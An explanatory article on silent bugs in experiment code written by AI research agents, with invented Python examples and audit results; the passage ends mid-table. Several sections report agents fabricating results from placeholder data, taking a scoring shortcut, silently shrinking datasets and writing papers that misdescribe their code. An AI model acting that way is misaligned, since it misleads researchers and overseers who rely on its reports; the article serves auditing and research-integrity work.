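# Silent bugs in experiment code written by AI research agents

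## What is a silent bug in an experiment run by an AI agent?

A research agent is a language model with tools, such as a code editor, a terminal and a web browser, that plans, codes, runs and writes up experiments with little human help. Most of these experiments run entirely on a computer, and many are machine learning experiments, in which the agent trains or alters a model and measures what changes. A silent bug is a fault in the experiment's code that raises no error message. The code finishes and produces a number, but the number measures something other than what the experiment was meant to measure.

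Silent bugs existed before AI agents. In 2006 the structural biologist Geoffrey Chang found a bug in a script for analysing protein structures and retracted five papers, as Buntz (2025) recounts in *Software broke scientific reproducibility. AI hallucinations made it worse*. Most kinds of bug in AI-written code also occur in code that people write, according to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025). With agents, however, a person may see only the final product of a long chain of code. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada et al., 2026), published in Nature, describes a system that covers the whole path from idea to finished paper. In the case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents debugged their own computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled camera-ready papers, while people helped mainly with logistics.

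### The loop, and where it stops

For *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built a typical pipeline. Separate language-model modules proposed an idea, turned it into testable hypotheses, wrote an implementation plan, judged the output, decided what to revise and outlined the paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the experiments. At each step, only some mistakes halt the work.

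| Step | What stops the agent | What passes without a message |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Almost nothing, since a plan is only text | An experiment that cannot test the hypothesis |
| Write code | Syntax errors and missing libraries, once the code runs | A wrong formula, column or default setting |
| Run | Crashes, exhausted memory, timeouts, arrays whose shapes do not fit | Arrays of the right shape with the wrong contents |
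| Read the output | A missing file, a score that is not a number | Any score in a believable range |
| Revise | A new crash | A faulty change that happens to raise the score |
| Write the paper | A document that fails to compile | A description of a procedure the code never ran |

Autoresearch, a small public program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, shows this imbalance. In Data Science Dojo's walkthrough, the agent edits a training script, trains a model for five minutes and then extracts a validation score and peak memory use from the log. If the score improved, the change becomes the new baseline; if not, the agent discards it. The agent reads the last 50 lines of the error log and attempts a repair only when a run gives no output. Its decisions therefore depend only on crashes and scores. A faulty edit that improves the score stays in the code, and later experiments build on it.

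Agents write their own checks, but a check can have the same omission it is meant to catch. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write follow-ups to scientists' papers. One agent planned to test four families of functions at two settings, then wrote a launch script that listed them at only one. It built its completion checker from that list, so the checker printed "41/41" and reported no missing outputs, although four planned runs had never started.

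### A definition

The distinction between silent bugs and crashes comes from software engineering. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) defines silent bugs as those that make a model compute or behave wrongly "without apparent symptoms like crash, hang, or an error message". The study covered TensorFlow, a widely used library for building neural networks, and Keras, its simpler programming interface. Three reviewers went through 1,168 closed bug reports and kept the 77 for which the framework's developers had acknowledged the bug, someone had reproduced it, the program had kept running, and a fix existed.

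In one of them, a user trained a tiny two-class model to 100% accuracy, saved it and loaded it straight back. Accuracy dropped to 50%, the level before training. The printed loss, which measures the model's error, stayed at zero throughout, so anyone who looked only at the loss would have missed the drop.

Tambon and colleagues studied faults in the framework and deliberately excluded users' own mistakes, so the term has to be adapted for agents' experiments. There, faults are most likely to be in the code that the agent wrote on top of the framework. A framework also has documentation that specifies what each function should do, whereas an experiment has a request from a user, a plan and eventually a paper, so its code has to be judged against the intended experiment. A silent bug in this setting is a fault in code that runs to the end without an error message but computes something other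 than what the agent or its user intended.

*Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes a closely related problem in ordinary software, "silent semantic failure", in which a coding agent submits a patch in all five of its runs and the patch is wrong every time. A test suite eventually exposes the error in ordinary software, but a new experiment rarely comes with a test suite.

### Why machine learning code is prone to them

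Training can compensate for faulty code. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce whatever loss the code computes on whatever data the code supplies. If a preprocessing bug scrambles one input column, the network can rely on the others. If a bug mislabels a tenth of the examples, the network still learns from the rest. In both cases, the loss falls and its curve looks normal. Tambon and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately introduced bugs, some of which did not change the model's accuracy.

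*RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, describes a bug that was not silent. An agent swapped in a different routine for attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on other words when it processes each word. A table called the mask sets which words may draw on which, and the new routine read it the opposite way round. The loss came out as "not a number", so the agent investigated, found the inverted mask and corrected it. If the same inversion had produced ordinary finite losses, training would have continued with the model drawing on the wrong words, and nothing in the log would have prompted the agent to look for a bug.

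It can also be hard to know what the right output would be. Software testers use the word oracle for any means of deciding whether an output is correct. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorts silent bugs in such libraries into nine types and concludes that eight lack a general oracle, because correctness depends on the function, its inputs and the surrounding code. The paper's tool found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, a major framework, and about three quarters had been there for more than three years, even though the code is public, heavily used and has a documented purpose. The right output of an experiment is harder to establish, because people run experiments to learn something they do not yet know.

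Finally, a somewhat worse score looks like an ordinary result, because scores vary with the random seed and the training settings, and many reasonable ideas fail. A method that lands two points below its baseline might contain a bug, or it might not work well. Trehan and Chopra saw models go on to test a hypothesis even when the baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks.

### Four things that leave the same trace

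Readers can't tell what caused a wrong number in a paper from the number alone. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight agent systems on 100 research tasks and sorted the failures by examining code, logs and reports together. Their cases show that the same kind of false claim can have very different causes.

Sometimes the agent invents the result. One agent tried to pool the findings of several nutrition trials but could not read the tables in one source because they were images. It wrote assumed averages into its script, pooled them, and reported effect sizes with confidence intervals. Fei and colleagues treat this as a borderline case of fabrication, partly because the agent labelled the step a "reconstruction". Still, even if the pooling code had been correct, the result would not have been based on measurements.

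A deliberate shortcut is different again, because real code produces a real score. One agent was given a task that required learning to solve equations from training data. It noticed that the instructions gave the exact solution to one of the equations, so it submitted that formula without opening the data, and its error was close to zero. The score no longer measured learning, but this was not a bug, because the code did what the agent intended.

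A report can be wrong even when the code's output is correct. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) includes a table of its own errors. One entry withdraws a figure of 63 out of 64, or 98.4%. The counts were correct, but the conclusion drawn from them was wrong because they covered only a subset of cases; the full table gave 63 out of 106.

In poor design, the code correctly implements a bad plan. In another of Fei and colleagues' cases, an agent compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network but gave only the simple model recent values of the target, a choice stated in a code comment. The simple model won by a factor of eight, and the agent's analysis showed that the withheld values carried the dominant signal. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found a design weakness that involved no faulty line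 of code. The researchers gave an agent system a list of 20 test datasets in random order, and it chose the first four in 82.4% of the runs that made a selection.

Silent bugs differ from other problems in how the result is repaired. Fixing a silent bug means changing the code to match the plan and running it again. Misreporting requires only correcting the paper, and bad design requires a new plan. If the agent fabricated the result or took a shortcut, the work still has to be done.

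### The dataset that shrinks

These distinctions are less clear in the following case. An agent loads 100,000 examples and runs out of memory. It edits the loader to keep the first 10,000, and the run finishes. Many steps later, it writes a paper that gives the dataset's size as 100,000.

The edit looks like a shortcut because it was deliberate, but the agent made it to get past an error and perhaps gained nothing in score. It also looks like misreporting, since the paper is false. If the agent meant to restore the full dataset and lost track, the leftover line is plainly a silent bug. This can easily happen in long sessions. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) warns that when a session outgrows the amount of text a model can hold, the system compresses the history and the agent may forget earlier details. And if the file lists examples by category, the first 10,000 may all belong to one class,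 a fault that nobody intended.

Researchers have given versions of this behaviour different names. Trehan and Chopra call it implementation drift, after seeing their agent respond to timeouts and other obstacles by switching to something simpler or running in a "sample" mode. Lee and colleagues call it self-directed scope reduction. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover known findings, classifies running on very few samples as "laziness", separately from "unsound implementation", its category for bugs that corrupt results.

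The closest documented match comes from Luo and colleagues, who flipped 30% of the labels in a test set so that a legitimate model's expected accuracy was at most 70%. One run reported 71%. The generated code showed that the system had evaluated only a subset of the data, and accuracy on a small sample can be a point higher by chance. In another run, the system made up a synthetic dataset, and the reason logged was faster training or prototyping. Neither resulting paper disclosed the change. The stated motive was speed rather than memory, but a convenient substitution led to a misleading paper in the same way.

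A workable rule is to call the cut a silent bug if the agent had lost track of it, and a reporting failure if the log shows that the agent chose the cut and knew it still applied. Often the log doesn't show which happened. An auditor can still establish a paper-code mismatch, which is any difference between the method described in a paper and what its code does, whatever the cause. Mismatches are therefore easier to count than bugs, and the two counts should not be confused.

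### What a silent bug does to a result

Let Δ be the true effect of an intervention, the change whose effect the experiment is meant to measure: the score with the change minus the score without it. In a simplified picture, faulty code measures

observed difference = λΔ + (b₁ − b₀)

where λ is the share of the intervention that reaches the computation, and b₁ and b₀ are the errors that the bug adds to the scores with and without the change. Sound code has λ = 1 and no added errors. If a bug shifts both scores equally, the comparison survives even though each score is wrong.

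When the errors differ, a comparison can show an effect that doesn't exist. One of Fei and colleagues' agents reported that a simple model of building energy use beat a neural network by 22.4%. The agent calculated that figure correctly, but the neural network it used as the baseline had barely trained. The network's R² was 0.076, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The agent itself noted that values above 0.6 are typical.

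A bug can also hide an effect, either because λ is zero or because the errors cancel the gain. Another agent reimplemented a method for estimating body-clock time from gene activity, but its version predicted roughly the same hour for every sample, which is chance performance. The agent then presented this failure as an insight into how the method works. A false null result like this is especially awkward in AI safety research, where "no effect" or "no capability" can sound reassuring.

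In other cases the effect is real but its measured size is wrong. The table of errors in *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* lists a bug that treated "unknown" as "inactive"; correcting it lowered one task's count from 6 out of 8 to 2 out of 8. Bugs can also distort how certain a result appears, for example when repeats agree because they are copies. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) reports catching a bug of this kind, which reused stored responses across repeats, before its main runs.

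Even a number that matches expectations is only limited evidence that an experiment was run correctly. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), one agent reproduced a published figure almost exactly while using the wrong subset of the data.

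## What do these bugs look like in code?

Most of these bugs take up one or two lines that look reasonable on their own. The examples below use Python and, where it matters, PyTorch conventions. Snippets marked "invented" are teaching examples with made-up numbers. The other cases come from real projects, some written by agents and some not.

### Indexing

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At position t the model has read tokens 1 to t, and its label, the answer it should give, is token t + 1. The labels are therefore the input moved one place to the left. Leaving out that move changes the task:

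```python
# invented
logits = model(tokens)                          # one set of scores per position
loss = cross_entropy(logits, tokens)            # wrong: the label is the token just read
loss = cross_entropy(logits[:-1], tokens[1:])   # right: the label is the next token
```

Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, averaged over positions. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens spreads its probability roughly evenly, so its loss starts near ln 50,000, or 10.8. A small model's loss might level off at 3 or 4 with correct labels, but with unshifted labels the model only has to copy its input, and the loss falls towards zero. The loss on held-out text falls too, because the same faulty function computes it, so the usual check for memorisation doesn't reveal the bug. In the log this looks like an extraordinarily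 good run. The bug becomes obvious only when someone generates text with the model and it repeats the last token of the prompt over and over.

It's also possible to shift the labels twice. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many projects use to train language models, shifts the labels inside its own loss function. *Arctic Long Sequence Training* (2025), a paper on training with very long inputs, lays out the convention with a sequence of eight tokens. If a programmer who doesn't know about it shifts the labels beforehand, the result is this:

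```
# invented, following the library's convention
tokens           1  2  3  4  5  6  7     8
labels passed    2  3  4  5  6  7  8     -100
labels used      3  4  5  6  7  8  -100  -100
```

The value -100 makes the loss function skip a position. After reading token 1, the model now learns to predict token 3. The loss falls as usual but levels off too high, because guessing two tokens ahead is harder than guessing one. The log would look the same with a mediocre model or a badly chosen learning rate.

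The Arctic team ran into a milder version of the problem. They split each long sequence across several processors, and the library shifted the labels in each piece separately, which lost the first label of every piece after the first. In the eight-token example, token 5 drops out of training. With a million tokens split across eight processors, training would lose only seven labels, too few to show in any curve. The team changed the library's loss function to accept labels that are already shifted.

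Agents make indexing errors in time series as well. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents that explore a dataset, build an evaluation for it and then run dozens of experiments. In a task on forecasting exchange rates, the agents' code computed recent volatility from a window that included the current day's closing price, which a forecaster would not have yet. The mistake probably came down to something like this:

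```python
# invented reconstruction
vol = returns.rolling(10).std()            # wrong: the window includes today
vol = returns.rolling(10).std().shift(1)   # right: the window ends yesterday
```

The forecasts would then have used information from the future, and the log would have shown a lower error. Another agent, assigned to criticise the evaluation code, caught the bug before the main experiments began.

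Overlapping windows leak information in a similar way. *scicode-lint* (2026), which presents a tool for finding methodological bugs in scientific Python, gives an example from a published forecasting project. The code cut one long series into overlapping windows before dividing them into training and test sets. If windows of 100 values start one step apart, neighbouring windows share 99 values. A model can then score well on a test window largely because it trained on a neighbouring one.

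A reference program makes errors like these much easier to find. For *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), an agent developed cosmology software and checked it against an established program, CLASS-PT. The agent's code spaced a grid linearly where it needed logarithmic spacing, mixed up odd and even points in an interpolation, and left three matrices incomplete. The agent resolved ten of the 15 recorded issues without human help by rerunning the reference tests. Another error was a wrong factor of h³, where h is a constant of about 0.7 that sets the scale of cosmic distances. It made the curve wrong by a factor of about three but didn't change its shape, so comparing the shapes of curves could not reveal it. A physicist noticed that the magnitude was wrong.

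### Loss

A classifier produces one raw score per class. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. PyTorch's cross-entropy function applies softmax itself, so the scores go through softmax twice if the model already ends with it.

```python
# invented
probs = softmax(model(x))
loss = cross_entropy(probs, y)      # wrong: applies softmax to probabilities
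loss = cross_entropy(model(x), y)   # right: takes the raw scores
```

Suppose there are ten classes and the model gives the right class a probability of 1 and the other nine 0. The second softmax treats these probabilities as raw scores and gives the right class e¹/(e¹ + 9e⁰) = e/(e + 9), or about 0.23. The loss is therefore -ln(e/(e + 9)), or about 1.46, and training cannot bring it lower. A model that gives every class equal probability has a loss of about 2.30. The highest loss the code can print is about 2.46, exactly 1 above the lowest, and occurs when the model gives a wrong class a probability of 1.

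Accuracy still rises, because softmax never changes which class has the highest score. The loss drops from 2.30 to perhaps 1.55 while accuracy climbs to 90%, and both curves have the usual shape. Only someone who knows that a classifier with 90% accuracy should have a much lower loss would suspect a problem. With 1,000 classes, however, the loss starts at 6.91 and cannot go below 5.91, so the model appears to have learned very little.

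The extra softmax also weakens training where it matters most. When the model is certain of a wrong answer, small changes to its raw scores hardly change the probabilities, so the mistake produces almost no correction. If an agent compares its new model, which outputs raw scores, with an old baseline that ends in softmax, the new model therefore has an advantage unrelated to the idea being tested.

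Padding causes a subtler error. Texts differ in length, so code fills the short ones up with a padding token to make a rectangular batch. The loss should ignore those positions:

```python
# invented
labels = tokens.clone()
labels[tokens == pad_id] = -100     # without this line, padding counts as text
```

Padding is very easy to predict, since one padding token is always followed by another. Suppose 40 of every 100 positions hold real text with an average loss of 3.0, and the loss on padding is close to zero. Without the second line, the code reports 0.4 × 3.0 = 1.2. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the loss and roughly measures how many tokens the model is choosing between. Here the true perplexity is 20 and the reported one is 3.3. If the agent then pads the same texts to 200 positions, the reported loss falls to 0.6. In an experiment on maximum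 input length, doubling the length would appear to halve the loss, although the model predicts the real text no better.

The correction can introduce another bug. Many projects use the end-of-text token as padding, so the line that excludes padding from the loss also excludes the real one at the end of every text. The model never learns to stop writing, and the problem doesn't show up in the loss.

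Unit conversions can go wrong even when training is sound. AlphaLab's language-modelling task measured bits per byte, which allows comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently:

bits per byte = (loss / ln 2) × (tokens / bytes)

A loss of 3.0 nats per token, at four bytes per token, converts to 1.08 bits per byte. Forgetting to divide by ln 2 gives 0.75, and lower is better. The best genuine score in *AlphaLab* was 0.758, so a run with that error would have ranked first. One of the models tested, GPT-5.1-mini, failed to implement the conversion correctly. It used its entire budget of 50 experiments on runs with broken evaluation, and the agent directing the campaign diagnosed the problem only afterward.

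### Metric

Evaluation code usually processes test examples in batches, and it is tempting to average the batch scores:

```python
# invented
accs = [accuracy(model(x), y) for x, y in batches]
print(mean(accs))                       # wrong if batches differ in size
print(total_correct / total_examples)   # right
```

A script might evaluate a model on 1,000 test examples in 15 batches of 64 and a last batch of 40. If the model averages 80% on the full batches and scores 50% on the last one, the code adds up fifteen scores of 80% and one of 50%, divides by 16 and prints 78.1%. The model actually got 768 + 20 = 788 examples right, which is 78.8%. The printed figure is too low because the last batch makes up 4% of the data but gets 6.25% of the weight.

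An error of 0.7 points is as large as many published improvements. The error also depends on the batch size. If the agent evaluates the baseline in one batch of 1,000 and the new method in batches of 64, identical predictions produce scores 0.7 points apart, and both scores look ordinary in the log.

For some metrics, averaging the scores of separate batches can give the wrong result even when the batches are the same size. The F1 score, common in detection tasks, is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct detections, FP false alarms and FN misses. A batch with one correct detection and no errors scores 1.0, and a batch with one correct detection, four false alarms and four misses scores 0.2. The average of the two scores is 0.6, but pooling the counts first gives 4/12, or 0.33.

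In the clearest agent-written example, the bug produced a perfect score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) shows code from an agent competing to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, or whether they rated them a tie.

```python
# simplified from the agent's code
y = df[["winner_model_a", "winner_model_b", "winner_tie"]].idxmax(axis=1)
loss = log_loss(y[val], pred, labels=[0, 1, 2])    # gives 0.0 for any predictions
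```

The first line returns the name of the winning column, such as "winner_model_b". In the comment beside it, the agent assumed the line would return 0, 1 or 2. Log loss adds up a penalty for each example according to the probability given to the true class. None of the names matched the numbers in the list, so the function had no penalties to add and returned 0.0.

That score would mean that the model had been right and completely certain every time. Hambardzumyan and colleagues demonstrate the bug on three examples where the predictions gave the true outcome a 30% chance. The correct loss for these is 1.20, which is worse than the 1.10 from guessing one third for each outcome. A person might have been suspicious of a perfect score on a question of human taste, but the program searching for better solutions compared only the scores, so it took this solution as its best candidate, and no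 later one could have beaten it.

A reversed metric does its damage at the same point, when the program chooses what to keep:

```python
# invented
if val_loss > best:                 # wrong: a lower loss is better
    best = val_loss
    save(model)
    print("new best", best)
```

If the code reverses the comparison that decides whether a model has improved, it keeps every change that makes the model worse. It logs each of these changes as a "new best", so an agent that doesn't check the direction of the comparison sees steady progress. In detection tasks, a reversal often produces a score below chance. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the code flips the sign of the detector's output, a good detector with an AUROC of 0.85 scores 0.15. An agent could report that as a failed method, although a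 useless detector would have scored near 0.5.

Sometimes the formula is right but the code applies it to the wrong data. In AlphaLab's traffic-forecasting task, some experiments reported scores from a quick trial on 10 cases, and these appeared on the leaderboard next to scores from the full 6,034. In its task of speeding up GPU programs, the correctness check used the faster program's output as the reference. *AlphaLab* says this made the check trivially permissive. The code may have been comparing the output with itself, because just swapping the two inputs would hardly loosen a test whose tolerance is normally a tiny fraction of the reference value. The criticising agent found this mistake before the experiments, and people found the mixed-up traffic scores during manual review.

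Bugs in grading code can cause errors much larger than the effects under study. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines a benchmark whose grader changed the state it was grading and did not restore it. The recorded success rate was 94.3%, and the correct one was 65.5%. Correcting the bug lowered each agent's success rate by 24 to 34 percentage points and changed the order at the top, so comparing agents would not have cancelled out the error. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports an error in measuring cost. The code added usage from a log entry to usage from another entry nested inside it, although both recorded the same response. This exactly doubled the measured cost in 70 of 134 runs and left it correct in 46.

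One script can contain several such bugs. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an agent at Amazon repeatedly rewrite the training script for a book recommender. A second model reviewed the script before each run, and on its first use it corrected 14 hidden bugs in a single pass. Two were errors in the evaluation loop or in how it combined scores, and two were in the code that feeds data to several processors. Most of the others would have wasted time or memory, so 14 is a poor estimate of how many would have changed a result. The bugs were corrected before the run, so there is no score from the faulty version for comparison.

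### Seeding

Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A seed fixes those choices so that someone can repeat a run. Researchers repeat the experiment with different seeds and report the spread to show how much a result varies by chance.

```python
# invented
for run in range(5):
    set_seed(42)                    # wrong: every run makes the same choices
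    scores.append(train_and_test())

for run in range(5):
    set_seed(run)                   # right
    scores.append(train_and_test())
```

The first loop trains the same model five times. The log shows five completed runs, and the paper reports 84.2 ± 0.0. The average is a valid result for one seed, but the spread is meaningless. Statistical tests divide a difference by its spread, so with a spread of zero even a trivial gain looks certain. On GPUs, tiny rounding differences can change the zero to 0.01, which is harder to spot because the method just looks unusually stable.

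A seed can also have no effect. *scicode-lint* found a published speech-synthesis script that accepts a seed on the command line, with 42 as the default, but never passes it to the random number generator. Runs that should be identical then differ, even though the configuration lists a seed. An ignored setting can also disable an experiment's main intervention. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports that the AI Scientist, an agent system from Sakana AI, kept a parameter at 2 when it had planned to vary it from 2 to 5.

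An agent-written seeding bug appears in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026). The original code gave each test problem its own seed. The agent wrote a replacement that ran the problems one after another, and its version drew the random numbers differently. In outline, the change could look like this:

```python
# invented
for p in problems:                  # original: a fresh generator for each problem
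    solve(p, rng=make_rng(seed + p.id))

rng = make_rng(seed)                # replacement: one generator for all problems
for p in problems:
    solve(p, rng=rng)
```

Both versions use the same seed, and the log would show this. In the replacement, though, the random numbers for the second problem depend on how many the first one used. A method that draws more numbers on the first problem therefore gets different ones on later problems, so the comparison reflects luck as well as the quality of the method. In the documented case, a review step compared the new code with the baseline's. The agent then restored the separate seeds, reran the candidate and told the user what had happened.

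Stored results can make repeated runs meaningless too. In a case from *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an agent was choosing training data over several rounds, and its evaluation script kept returning old scores from a cache. A typical cause is a cache that identifies a model by name when the name stays the same after retraining:

```python
# invented
if model_name in cache:             # same name, new weights
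    return cache[model_name]
```

The agent found and fixed the cache bug in the third round, but its first results were already contaminated. The log for a bug like this often shows two different models with exactly the same score. The same agent also spent six rounds trying to match or beat a correctly measured but noisy score of 0.52 on 50 examples. The standard error of that score from chance alone is about 0.07, and the rounds just before and after it scored 0.44 and 0.42.

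### Fallbacks

Programmers often keep long experiments from crashing by writing code that catches an error and continues with a default value. The default value then ends up in the data, which hides the failure.

```python
# invented
try:
    score = grade(answer)
except Exception:
    score = 0.0                     # a crashed grader now counts as a wrong answer
```

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. The grader marks 60 as solved and 20 as failed, and crashes on the other 20. The reported success rate depends entirely on the fallback:

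| What the code does with the 20 crashes | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Records a failure | 60 out of 100, or 60% |
| Leaves them out | 60 out of 80, or 75% |
| Records a success | 80 out of 100, or 80% |

The true rate could be from 60% to 80%. The error also affects comparisons, because crashes rarely affect both arms equally. If a new method writes longer answers and the grader fails on long answers, scoring those answers as zero makes the method look worse than it is. Leaving them out may make it look better than it is, if the long answers were to harder questions.

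Public benchmarks contain both kinds. *Rollout Cards* (2026) examines the code of several well-known ones. OSWorld, which tests agents on computer tasks, gives a score of 0 if a file is missing during evaluation. ScienceAgentBench gives 0 when its code can't find a score in the judge model's reply. HELM, a broad test suite for language models, silently skips empty results. A zero can be right if the agent was supposed to create the missing file, but the stored score doesn't show whether that was the case.

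A grade can also go missing without a crash. Many agent benchmarks start grading when the agent takes a particular closing action. If the surrounding program ends the conversation some other way, the grader may never run. According to *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, benchmarks usually store the missing grade as a failure.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the reliability of evaluation scores, describes a bug in a 3,700-line program for comparing research agents. A part written in Python and a part written in Go used different meanings for a value passed between them, so every script failure was recorded in the database as a success. Unit tests, integration tests and reading the output all missed the bug, and the developers found it only by examining the database.

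Prompts sometimes instruct agents to write fallbacks. AlphaLab's standing prompt tells the agents that write experiments to wrap the main program in an error handler and save partial results if it fails. It also tells them to drop missing values or replace them with zero. This is sensible advice for keeping expensive jobs running, and *AlphaLab* traces no false result to it. Still, partial results need to be labeled as partial, or later code will treat them as complete. Similarly, replacing an unknown volatility with zero makes the market look perfectly calm in the model's input data.

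Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) describe a more elaborate fallback in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which proposes questioning researchers about code that AI has written for them. A team uses a program, about 70% of it written by coding agents, to try out many ways of fine-tuning a model. The program combines accuracy, a regression test and a safety score into one number and automatically passes the best-scoring model on to other teams. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the team lead says the program excludes it. A colleague then opens the code and finds that the program fills in each missing metric with the median of the completed runs.

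The case is constructed. Bodkin and colleagues state that Claude Fable generated the scenario, that they edited it, and that it describes no actual team or audit. It therefore says nothing about how common such code is. The mechanism is realistic, though, since filling gaps with a median is a routine way to clean data, and a small calculation shows what it can do to a ranking:

```python
# invented
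for metric in ["accuracy", "regression", "safety"]:
    runs[metric] = runs[metric].fillna(runs[metric].median())
runs["total"] = runs[["accuracy", "regression", "safety"]].mean(axis=1)
promote(runs["total"].idxmax())
```

| Run (invented numbers) | Accuracy | Regression test | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.850 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.860 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.867 |
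| D, stopped early | 0.86 | 0.90 (filled in) | 0.90 (filled in) | 0.887 |

Run D wins because it had the best accuracy and the program gave it middling scores on two tests that it stopped before completing and might have failed. The log shows four scored runs and a winner at 0.887, and the other teams receive a model whose safety nobody has measured.

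## How often do audits of AI research systems find wrong or unfaithful code?

An audit of an AI research system compares the papers the system wrote with their artifacts, meaning the code, logs, configuration files and raw outputs behind them. Several teams have published such audits since early 2025, and the failure rates they report range from zero to 100%. Much of the spread comes from what each team counted as a failure. Depending on the team, failures included crashed experiments, data the agent made up, scores that changed when someone reran the code, or method sections that described a different algorithm from the one in the code. Silent bugs contribute to some of these counts, but none of the teams counted them separately.

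### Experiments that never produced a result

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the first version of Sakana AI's system, which tries out ideas by editing a working experiment that the user must supply. They supplied a small film-recommendation program and asked for ways to save energy. They contributed two ideas and the system added ten. The system used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its language model, and a coding assistant called Aider had up to five attempts at each idea.

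The experiments for five of the twelve ideas (42%) never ran because the system could not fix its own coding errors and often cycled through the same faulty versions. The other seven ideas led to papers, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper claimed that its algorithm saved energy because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had gone up.

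The three evaluators made these judgments themselves, using one dataset and one starting program. Their best-known figure is about crashes, so any silent bugs must be among the seven experiments that finished, including the one with the parameter stuck at 2. Beel and colleagues mention many similar examples but give no count. A stronger coding model would probably have got the other five experiments to run, though not necessarily correctly.

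An agent that can't get its experiment to run may also make up the result. For *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 research tasks from workshops at three machine learning conferences. They picked ten of these tasks by hand and gave them to Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. Later papers quote a figure of about 80%, which comes from only these ten tasks.

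Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found these cases by reading the code and logs. Experienced conference reviewers also noticed implausible values, such as a score of 0.65 for random sampling that should have been near 0.5, but they focused on the text of the papers and caught fewer cases. Chen and colleagues found from the agent's logs that the problem often began with a runtime error or a missing library. The agent then made up the missing results, even when it had been instructed not to fabricate anything.

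The figure of eight in ten is often used, but it comes from only ten tasks, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. One of the two judges was also the model that had written the code, and it gave clearly higher scores than the other judge. Chen and colleagues found that their automated judge disagreed with human reviewers no more than two people disagree with each other, but they compared review scores for qualities such as clarity and soundness, not counts of invented results.

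Most of these failures are fabrication and not silent bugs, although the count doesn't separate out placeholders that the agent simply forgot to replace.

### Discoveries that people checked

People read the code written by the system described in *CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025). The system, from the Allen Institute for AI, combines ideas from research papers with a library of working code examples. It proposed about 2,000 experiments on language-model agents in simulated environments. An expert chose 50 and added brief comments, and the system tried to build each one five times. The 250 runs produced programs averaging about 500 lines, after roughly 16 rounds of debugging each.

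For 19 of the 50 ideas, the system flagged a result from at least one run as interesting. Three outside researchers reviewed these claimed discoveries as they would review conference papers, and the team read the code and tried to replicate the results. Six of the 19 passed these checks as at least minimally sound and slightly new. Jansen and colleagues warn that the system's papers can differ greatly from what the code does, so a reviewer who sees only the paper may not be able to judge the work.

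A discovery could be rejected because it was unsound or because it wasn't new, so the 13 rejections are not a count of bugs. Selecting interesting results can also raise the share that are faulty. Suppose 20 of 100 runs contain a bug, and half of the faulty runs look interesting but only a tenth of the sound ones do. The system would then flag ten faulty runs and eight sound ones, so more than half of its discoveries would be wrong even though only a fifth of its runs had bugs.

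### Method sections set beside the code

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared five research systems on the same tasks. One was the team's own system, also called ScientistOne. Other developers built the other four, which were AI Scientist-v2 (the successor to the system that Beel and colleagues tested), AutoResearchClaw, DeepScientist and AI-Researcher. All five ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as scheduling database transactions or sending data between clouds cheaply, for a total of 75 papers. The team calls its procedure a Chain-of-Evidence audit because every claim in a paper should be traceable to a recorded source.

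Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each paper's method section with the submitted program several times, and the majority verdict counted. A paper failed only if it described a fundamentally different algorithm from the one in the program, not if it merely left out details. People checked a sample of the verdicts.

The team also tested whether the papers' scores were real. Each task has an official program that scores solutions, so the auditors could run the submitted code again and compare the result with the score in the paper. They allowed a relative difference of

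max(1%, 3σ / |mean score|)

where σ is the standard deviation across five runs of the scoring program. This gives noisy tasks more room. On one task the score depends partly on the speed of the hardware, so the auditors left it out, and 12 papers per system remained.

| System | Method matches code | Score reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 15 | 5 of 12 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 12 |
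| DeepScientist | 5 of 15 | 11 of 12 |
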